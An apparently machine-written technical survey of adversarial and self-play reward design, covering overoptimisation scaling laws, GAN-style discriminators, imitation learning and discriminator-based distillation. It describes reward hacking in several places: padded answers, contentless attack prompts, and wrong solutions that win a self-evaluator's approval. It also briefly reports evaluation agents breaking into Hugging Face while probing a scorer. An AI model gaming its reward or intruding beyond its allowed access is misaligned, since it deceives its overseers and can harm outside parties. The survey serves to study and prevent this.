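# Adversarial and Self-Play Reward Design: Training a Model Against an Evaluator That Keeps Being Updated

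## Why a fixed reward gets exploited, and what updating it means

Adversarial and self-play reward design is a family of methods for training AI models in which the source of the reward changes during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers fix a scoring rule, and the model learns to produce whatever the rule scores highly, including outputs that score well only because the rule has errors. In adversarial and self-play methods, something, usually another model, searches during training for outputs that get higher scores than they deserve or for inputs on which the model behaves badly. Developers then train the scorer, the model or both on what it finds. The approach borrows from game theory and from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique for training one neural network against another.

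### Reinforcement learning from a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this assignment is called the policy. The policy samples answers, an evaluator gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In adversarial methods, the policy is usually called the generator.

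For some tasks the evaluator can be a grader, meaning program code such as a test suite. For most writing and advice no such code exists, and developers train a reward model instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

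P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Developers rarely let the policy chase this reward freely. They subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes an answer than the starting model did. It is zero when the two models are identical. The policy therefore maximises

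average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets how much the movement costs.

Most of the updates in this literature use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes better-than-expected outputs more likely and clips its objective to remove the gain from changing their probabilities too far in a single update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes the expected score from that group, so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO trains to estimate that score. Reinforcement-learning texts call this network a critic, but it is different from the fault-finding critics that some adversarial methods train.

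### Proxy reward and gold score

Both algorithms optimise for the evaluator's scores, even where those scores are wrong. The literature therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the gold score, the best available independent measure of real quality. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while real quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the difference between true and proxy reward for each prompt and answer. It attributes the problem to compression, meaning that an evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. If the fabricated one is easier to produce, optimisation favours it.

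Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 series models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

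The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000.

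Several ways of reducing the decline had limited effect. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The popular KL penalty acted like early stopping in this experiment and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

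They attributed the fall itself mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, so the policy writes longer and longer answers. At some point the extra length stops helping readers, but the score keeps rising.

More data of the same kind helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks a fall in the gold reward. Under this law, doubling the gain by adding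 data requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. However, the proof assumes that the pairs for labelling are chosen without knowledge of the prompts to come or of how good the answers are. Adversarial methods choose cases because the evaluator seems to be wrong about them, so the theorem as it stands does not cover these methods.

Gao and colleagues also estimated what a developer would gain by retraining the reward model along the way. Split the distance d into k equal stretches and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same every time and the distances add up, the total is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to

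R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one reward model to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so the returns diminish. Retraining does not change the α term, which includes the loss from noise in the scores. Picking the top-scoring answers also picks answers whose scores were inflated by noise, and a new reward model with equally noisy scores has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate from their single-round curves and did not run the repeated training, so it is best read as a reason to expect some benefit from updating.

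They also excluded failures in which a policy actively manipulates its evaluator, because their models were too weak to do this, but current models can. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff from METR, an AI-evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI before writing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to their report, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

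### A reward that searches for its own errors

Retraining on fresh samples updates the evaluator, but it doesn't include a search for the evaluator's mistakes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed adding one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so learns to close its eyes. They attributed such failures to an imbalance between a capable agent that searches for loopholes and a static reward function that cannot respond.

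"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests, under the heading "adversarial reward functions", making the reward an agent as well. This reward agent would explore, looking for situations that the trained system rates as high in reward but that a human labels as low. The paper notes the resemblance to generative adversarial networks and says the checking agent must be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks. It doesn't explain that sense, but a plausible reading is that the checker needs an advantage only at checking, such as more computing time, tools or an answer key, and need not be more capable overall.

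In the same list of remedies, Amodei and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite for cases where an agent can influence its own reward, which is to train the reward function in advance, without any interaction with the agent, and then freeze it. Freezing prevents the generator's outputs from changing the evaluator, but it also prevents the evaluator from learning about loopholes the generator discovers later. The methods in this field train the evaluator on the generator's outputs so that it can learn about those loopholes, which leaves it open to the generator's influence.

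Their common procedure is a loop of five steps:

1. The generator answers a batch of prompts, and the current evaluator scores the answers.
2. A searcher looks for hard cases: answers that the evaluator scores too high, or prompts on which the generator fails.
3. An outside check, a source of truth independent of both learners, decides whether each suspected failure is real.
4. Developers update the evaluator with the confirmed failures, by further training, by rewriting its criteria or by patching its code.
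5. The generator trains on the new reward, and the loop starts again.

The search has to follow the generator as it changes. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that high accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee that an evaluator can still tell good from bad among the generator's current answers to a single prompt. GRPO depends on that ability because it compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the reward gives no direction for the update.

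*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a system that trains an attacking model and a defending model in turn. When the attacker was rewarded only for its success rate, as judged by a safety evaluator, the reward kept rising while the attacks lost their content. In one case, the original request sought someone's social security number, but the attacker's version contained only rules for formatting the response. The evaluator still gave such prompts high rewards. The attacker had hacked its reward, and a defender trained on these prompts would have learned little about real attacks.

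In the other experiment, from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy on reasoning problems improved at first, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Supplying the evaluator with the true answers for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Surprisingly, supplying them for only 1% also worked. This is encouraging for tasks with known answers, but the experiment doesn't show what could serve the same purpose for an essay or a piece of advice.

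Not every method carries out all five steps. Some have no outside check except another model's judgement, and some forms of red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly) retrain the generator but not the evaluator. Wang and colleagues warn that even when both keep learning, the generator and evaluator may adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

### The game between generator and evaluator

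Game theory can model two learners with opposed aims as players in a minimax game, where one player maximises the quantity that the other minimises. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

In an invented example, a generator can collect undeserved reward either by padding its answers or by agreeing with whatever the user believes. The evaluator can penalise only one of these behaviours in each round. The numbers give the undeserved reward, which the generator tries to maximise and the evaluator tries to minimise.

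| | Evaluator penalises padding | Evaluator penalises agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator pads** | 0 | 4 |
| **Generator agrees** | 2 | 0 |

A fixed evaluator does badly here. The generator can collect 2 every round by agreeing with the user if the evaluator always penalises padding, or 4 by padding if it always penalises agreement. An evaluator that switches in response to the generator's last move only leads both players to keep switching, because in every cell of the table one of them would do better by changing its choice.

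At equilibrium, both players must choose at random. Suppose the evaluator penalises padding in two thirds of the rounds. Padding then earns an average of 4 × 1/3 and agreeing earns 2 × 2/3. Both equal 4/3, so the generator gains nothing by favouring either habit. If the generator pads in one third of the rounds, its average reward is 4/3 whichever habit the evaluator penalises, so the evaluator has no reason to favour either choice.

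The mixing evaluator cuts the undeserved reward from 2, the lowest a fixed choice could achieve, to 4/3. Hacking can persist at equilibrium because equilibrium means only that neither side can improve alone. How much remains depends on what the evaluator can detect. An evaluator that could penalise both habits at once would cut the undeserved reward to zero.

The main variants fill the roles in this contest differently.

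| Variant | Who or what searches | What changes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator with reference answers | A discriminator that learns to tell the generator's outputs from the references | Discriminator and generator | The reference answers, on the assumption that they are good |
| Attacks on a reward model | An attacking model that hunts for poor answers with high scores | Reward model, then generator | Human labels, or disagreement with other reward models |
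| Patching of coded graders | A model that tries to pass the tests without doing the task | The grader's code, then the generator | Correct solutions that must still pass, and review of the suspected exploits |
| Critics | A critic that names a specific fault in an answer | Critic and generator | A tool or judge that verifies the named fault |
| Changing rubrics | A judge model that compares recent answers and writes new criteria | Rubric and generator | Human preferences or reference answers; sometimes none |
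| Self-play rewards | The model itself, in another role or an earlier version | One or both roles, often with shared weights | Code execution, the rules of a game or human-written examples; sometimes none |
| Iterated red-teaming | Human testers or an attacking model | The generator, often the attacker, less often the evaluator | Human review, or a safety classifier that the attacker may learn to exploit |

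## The generator–discriminator game

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the simplest complete case of a generator and an evaluator that learn against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained one network to produce images and another, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the first network. The paper compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does. This game can be solved mathematically, unlike most of the methods that grew out of it, and the solution shows what a discriminator's score measures.

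### The objective and the best discriminator

Let p_ref(y) be the probability of an output y among the reference outputs, p_gen(y) its probability under the generator, and D(y) the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that y is a reference. The two networks play a minimax game over the quantity

V = E_ref[ln D(y)] + E_gen[ln(1 − D(y))]

where E_ref and E_gen are averages over reference outputs and generated outputs. The discriminator maximises V by giving references values near 1 and generated outputs values near 0. The generator minimises V. It has no influence on the first term, so it can only lower V by producing outputs that the discriminator takes for references.

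To find the best discriminator, hold the generator fixed and look at a single output y. Its contribution to V is p_ref(y) ln D + p_gen(y) ln(1 − D). The derivative with respect to D is zero when p_ref(y)/D = p_gen(y)/(1 − D), which gives

D*(y) = p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + p_gen(y))

The best discriminator therefore measures only how common an output is among the references relative to the generator's outputs. An output three times as common among the references gets a score of 0.75, whether it is a good argument or a spelling mistake.

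Now put D* back into V. Write m for the half-and-half mixture of the two distributions, so that p_ref + p_gen = 2m. Then ln D* equals ln(p_ref/m) − ln 2, and ln(1 − D*) equals ln(p_gen/m) − ln 2. The average of ln(p_ref/m) over the references is the KL divergence from p_ref to the mixture, and the same goes for p_gen. The sum is

V = −ln 4 + KL(p_ref ‖ m) + KL(p_gen ‖ m) = −ln 4 + 2 × JSD(p_ref, p_gen)

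JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL divergences. It is zero only if the generator and reference distributions are identical, so the generator does best against the best discriminator by reproducing the reference distribution exactly. D* is then one half for every output, and the game is at equilibrium.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator reaches this equilibrium under strict conditions. The discriminator must reach its optimum after every generator update, and the updates must change p_gen directly and in small enough steps. The generator treats the discriminator as fixed during each step. Near D*, a slight change in the discriminator barely affects V, so a small step still reduces the divergence, but a large one may not. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, the option that requires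 the least computation. In practice, the two networks can cycle instead of settling.

### A worked example

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they are short or long, and that 50% of the reference answers and 90% of the generator's answers are short. The best discriminator gives each short answer a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, and each long answer a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

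Minimising ln(1 − D) is the same as maximising a reward of −ln(1 − D). A short answer gets a reward of about 0.44 and a long one about 1.79, so the generator starts writing more long answers. If the discriminator returns to its optimum after each shift, the rewards change as follows.

| Generator's share of short answers | D* short | D* long | Reward short | Reward long | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
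| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.021 |

The advantage of long answers shrinks as the generator produces more of them. When half its answers are short and half are long, both lengths earn ln 2, or about 0.69, so the reward no longer favors either. If the generator overshoots to 30% short answers, short answers earn more, and training moves it back toward an even split.

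If the developer stops updating the discriminator after the first row, the reward for long answers stays at 1.79, and the generator ends up writing only long answers. This is a simple case of reward hacking, because the generator's average reward triples, from 0.58 to 1.79, while its divergence from the references more than doubles, from 0.102 to 0.216. The first discriminator was the best possible one for the generator at that point, but it became a bad reward once the generator changed.

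The formula for the reward also matters. Early in training, the discriminator can give nearly everything the generator produces a score D close to 0. The reward −ln(1 − D) is almost flat there, so raising D from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested maximising ln D, which rises from −6.9 to −4.6 over the same range. This gives a stronger signal early in training without changing the equilibrium.

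### The discriminator's score as a reinforcement-learning reward

Pixel values are continuous, so the training algorithm can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the discriminator's output and use this to update an image generator. This doesn't work for text, because a language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token can't be changed slightly.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement-learning policy and using the discriminator's score for the complete sequence as the reward. To credit earlier choices, it used Monte Carlo search, which estimates the value of an unfinished sequence by sampling completions. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used the discriminator's score as a reward, and trained a modern language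 model with GRPO.

These algorithms need only a number for each answer. This makes them widely usable, but the number doesn't show which sentence was responsible for a high score. In the example above, a GRPO group of nine short answers and one long one has an average reward of 0.58. The long answer scores 1.21 above the average and each short answer 0.14 below it, so the update favours length.

The best-known version of this idea comes from control tasks such as simulated walking. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered an agent that receives recordings of an expert but no reward. One existing approach, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small errors then carry the agent into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger errors. The other approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for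 a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible. Many of those algorithms needed a great deal of computation because they ran reinforcement learning repeatedly inside the search.

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, skips the search and trains a discriminator on pairs of a state (the agent's situation) and an action. The object it matches is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state–action pair, with later visits counting for less. GAIL minimises

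JSD(occupancy of the policy, occupancy of the expert) − λ × entropy of the policy

where entropy measures how varied the policy's actions are and λ sets how much the variety is worth. The algorithm alternates between three steps: the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling its behaviour from the expert's, and the policy takes one step on the resulting reward. For the last step Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They label the agent's behaviour as 1 and the expert's as 0, so the cost ln D in their paper is the reward −ln(1 − D) here.

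"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine control tasks with varying amounts of expert data. On simulated bodies that were harder to control, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one task, moving an arm to a target, where it needed fewer demonstrations. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward.

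For a language model, the prompt can count as the state and the whole answer as a single action, so matching occupancy measures means matching the distribution of answers to each prompt. Ho and Ermon pointed out that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most possible state–action pairs, and an exact match would forbid all the missing ones. This problem is severe for language models because developers often have only one reference answer per prompt, so an exact match would be a word-for-word copy. The method is only useful if the discriminator learns features that carry over between prompts, such as a typical tone or structure, instead of memorising the references.

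The reward for an answer depends on the policy. In the worked example, a long answer earns 1.79 at the start and 0.69 at the end, although the answer hasn't changed. For this reason, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *GLARE*, a study of language models that continue meeting transcripts, against reading their discriminator's score as a measure of quality that is independent of the policy. Changes in the reward curve are weak evidence of improvement or decline in such a system, so developers have to measure progress in some other way.

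The score also depends on how the developer converts D into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) treats this conversion as a design choice separate from training the discriminator. The common conversions give quite different rewards at the start of the example.

| Reward | Short answer | Long answer | Where the signal is strong |
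|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.44 | 1.79 | Outputs the generator produces too rarely |
| ln D | −1.03 | −0.18 | Outputs the generator produces too often |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −0.59 | 1.61 | Both equally |

Chirra and colleagues had a language model write new conversion functions, trained an imitating policy with each one, and kept the functions whose policies behaved most like the expert. The function they found beat the standard ones on control tasks and simple games not used in the search, although they gave up the theoretical convergence guarantee to get it. The result suggests that mathematically derived rewards don't necessarily train the best policies.

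### Recovering a reward that survives training

A discriminator that has settled at one half everywhere is useless for training a new policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declines to class GAIL as full inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL doesn't recover a reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a discriminator that keeps the information in a separate component. Their method, AIRL, builds on a result from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which showed that one kind of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's own probability for each output. AIRL's discriminator has the form

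D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here s is the state, a the action and π(a|s) the policy's probability of taking that action. π is already known, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a|s), a learned score plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. At equilibrium D is still one half everywhere, but exp(f) now equals the expert's probability of taking the action, so f is not constant.

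In the short/long example, the best f is ln p_ref(y) whatever the generator does. It equals ln 0.5 for both lengths, and only the term −ln π changes as the generator shifts. This stability is an advantage over the plain discriminator, but the score recovered in this one-step case is only the log-probability of an answer among the references. A new policy trained on it with the same bonus for variety would reproduce the references. Without the bonus, it would settle on the most typical answer.

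A further problem in tasks with many steps is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two buttons. Button a leads to a room worth +1 and button b to a room worth −1, and the agent then returns to the corridor. An expert always presses a. A learner could infer that the room is good or that pressing a is good, because the demonstrations fit both. If someone then swaps which room each button leads to, an agent that has learned the value of the room presses b, but one that has learned the value of the button keeps pressing a and entering the bad room.

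Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The function g depends only on the state and is the reward to keep. The h terms absorb hints about progress towards the goal, which help in the original environment but mislead in a changed one. They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

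- the true reward depends only on the state and not on the action;
- each action in a given state leads to one certain next state;
- a chain links any two states, in which each neighbouring pair can follow from some common state;
- the demonstrations come from an optimal expert, and the training reaches its optimum.

Text generation meets the condition that outcomes be certain, since adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text. It does not meet the condition that states be linked. A partial text can only follow from the same text without its last token, so no such chain connects texts of different lengths. Human writers are not optimal experts either. The proof therefore does not guarantee that AIRL would recover a true reward for writing.

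In experiments on simulated bodies, AIRL's learned reward still worked after the body changed, but not as well as the true reward. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running normally, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy turned the ant around and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, and the original GAIL policy, transferred without retraining, scored −58.8. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when the environment stayed the same. In that setting, restricting the reward to depend only on states could lower scores. On a running task called half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 without the restriction and 891.9 with it.

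Fu and colleagues also found that the rewards at the end of training were hard to optimise from scratch. A discriminator fitted to the latest policy can stop detecting the mistakes of earlier policies, which a new policy starts out making. They reduced the effect by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 iterations.

### Comparison with training on preferences

A discriminator and a preference-trained reward model both score outputs, and they can use the same formula. Chi and colleagues train their discriminator with the Bradley–Terry model, on pairs of one reference answer and one generated answer. The reference is always labeled the winner because of where it came from, whereas in preference training a person reads both answers and picks one.

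| | GAN-style training | Ordinary preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator learns from | Reference outputs against the generator's current outputs, labelled by origin | Pairs of answers, labelled by human judgement |
| What the score estimates | How much more common an output is among the references than in the generator's work | How strongly people would prefer an answer |
| When the evaluator changes | After every generator step or every few steps | Before the policy is optimised, then usually not until a new round of labelling |
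| Where training settles | Generator and references have the same distribution, and the score is flat | The evaluator is fixed, so there is no game: the policy settles at the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty |
| Whether the final evaluator is reusable | Not as a plain discriminator; an AIRL-style score can be, under strong assumptions | Yes, for answers similar to those in its training data |

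The two approaches also require different human input. In preference training, people judge answers and do not need to supply good examples, since they can pick the better of two poor answers or recognise a good one they could not have written. In GAN-style training, people only choose the references, which must already show what the developer wants.

A GAN and a policy trained with a KL penalty settle at different points. In the short/long example, the GAN stops at 50% long answers because half of the reference answers are long. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). If the policy starts at 90% short answers and the reward model scores long ones two points higher, it ends at 45% long answers with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.5. As β falls towards zero, the share of long answers approaches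 100%.

### Why matching is not maximising

Unlike a maximiser, a matching generator gains nothing by producing a rewarded feature more often than the reference data does, because an updated discriminator lowers the reward for whatever the generator overproduces. This is the main appeal of GANs as a defence against reward hacking, but it applies only to features the discriminator can detect, and real discriminators can't detect everything.

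A drawback is that the generator also learns to reproduce the references' faults. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers contain a factual error, but only 1% of the generator's answers do. The best discriminator scores an answer with an error at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83, which gives a reward of 1.79. It scores an answer without one at 0.49, which gives a reward of 0.67. Because answers with errors get a higher reward, the generator will add errors until its error rate matches that of the references.

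Outputs better than any reference do even worse. If no reference contains a correct proof of some theorem, p_ref is zero for every correct proof, so the best discriminator gives each one a reward of zero. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learning generally isn't meant to outperform the expert, although some methods add mechanisms for doing so. They contrast copying an expert's actions with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer why the expert acts that way and can in principle produce a policy better than the demonstrations.

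A generator can also lose reward for differences that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and colleagues stress that the recorded continuation of a meeting is only one of several reasonable ones, yet their discriminator learns to rank it above everything the generator writes, including continuations that a participant would have found just as sensible. These problems matter less when the references are far better than the generator's answers, because most of the difference between them is then quality, and moving towards the references improves the answers. As the generator catches up, more of the remaining difference is habit, formatting and error.

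## Discriminators trained on reference answers

Developers who have good reference answers but no reliable way to score new ones usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each reference token by token. This is behavioural cloning for text, so small errors can again lead the model into situations its training never covered. A discriminator reduces this problem because it scores answers the model wrote itself. Several research groups have recently trained language models with discriminators, using references from a stronger model, experts or ordinary human writers.

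### One training step with a teacher's answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger teacher model, and it is called black-box when the developer can get the teacher's text but not its probabilities. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

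The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score. After a warm-up for both models, each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator gives each answer y a score D(y), which serves as the reward.
3. GRPO updates the student on these rewards, scaled by the group's standard deviation.
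4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs. Each pair contains one of the student's answers and the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

The discriminator's loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the teacher's answer wins:

loss = ln(1 + exp(D(student) − D(teacher)))

The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores two points higher than the student's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the student's answer scores two points higher. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the score difference also grows, from 0.12 to 0.50 to 0.88, so the discriminator learns most from student answers that it scores above the teacher's.

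Adding five points to the discriminator's score for every answer to a given prompt would change neither the pairwise loss nor the GRPO update, so the scores don't need to be comparable between easy and hard questions. When Ye and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with the ordinary GAN classification loss, the 3-billion-parameter student's rating fell from 48.9 to 47.9.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced these ratings by comparing the students' answers with its own reference answers. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 students on 500 held-out chatbot prompts, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets. The teacher scored 51.7 (329 tokens).

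| Student size | Before distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| 7 billion | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| 14 billion | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |

On three other sets of prompts, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought little improvement and sometimes did harm, while GAD still helped. The supervised students' answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher's than the GAD student's did, yet scored lower, which suggests they copied the teacher's phrasing more than its strengths. With few exceptions, human annotators preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the comparisons and the alternative's in fewer than 30%.

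Ye and colleagues tested whether updating the discriminator helps. They trained a discriminator on the outputs of a supervised student, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to hack this reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The supervised students' answers averaged about 320 tokens and the teacher's 329, so a slight preference for length in the frozen discriminator may have been enough to start the hacking. Training stayed stable to the end when the discriminator kept learning.

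Although training was stable, the student did not match the teacher perfectly. The 14-billion-parameter GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, a difference that is easy for a discriminator to detect and would have disappeared at a true equilibrium. The extra length also complicates the ratings, because a judge that favours long answers would exaggerate GAD's advantage. Nor are the ratings fully independent of model selection, because Ye and colleagues excluded saved versions with unacceptable lengths and then chose which version of each model to report by its GPT-4o rating.

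### A discriminator that reasons before it compares

GAD's discriminator produces a score in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. That may be enough to recognise a chatbot's style, but it is a poor way to check a mathematical answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, let the discriminator reason in writing before it judges. Their method, RARO, is meant for tasks where expert answers are plentiful but no program can check a new one. The discriminator, which they call a critic, receives a question with one expert answer and one policy answer, and must either say which is the expert's or declare a tie.

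The same language model plays both roles and learns both by reinforcement learning. In the mathematical tasks the rewards were:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies the expert answer | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie matters most once the policy has become good. Without it, a discriminator faced with two equally good answers has to guess, so the policy's reward is 0 or 1 at random. Declaring a tie gives the discriminator 0.55, while guessing gives it 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of another verdict. The policy then gets a steady 0.6. After about 150 training steps, around 70% of the verdicts were ties. The game is no longer strictly minimax, because the two rewards add up to 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict.

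Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks:

- Countdown, in which the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions.
- DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. The references were final answers without the working.
- Poetry, with about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged the model's poem against the original.

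They compared it with four methods that also need no verifier. Besides supervised fine-tuning, these were:

- rationalisation, in which the model first writes an explanation for each expert answer and then trains on both;
- iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs that favour the expert's answer;
- RL-Logit, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model.

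Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a program to check each answer, served as an upper bound for the two mathematical tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath accuracy (7 billion) | Poetry, wins against the original (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
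| Rationalisation | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 66.2 | not applicable |

RARO came close to RLVR on Countdown, where checking a proposed sum is much easier than finding it. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, RARO trailed RLVR by almost nine points. This pattern fits the idea that a discriminator can replace a verifier only as well as it can check answers. On Countdown, the policy also learned to keep trying combinations and reject those that came out too high or too low, although the expert answers contained no such search. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while the supervised model stayed at 40.7%.

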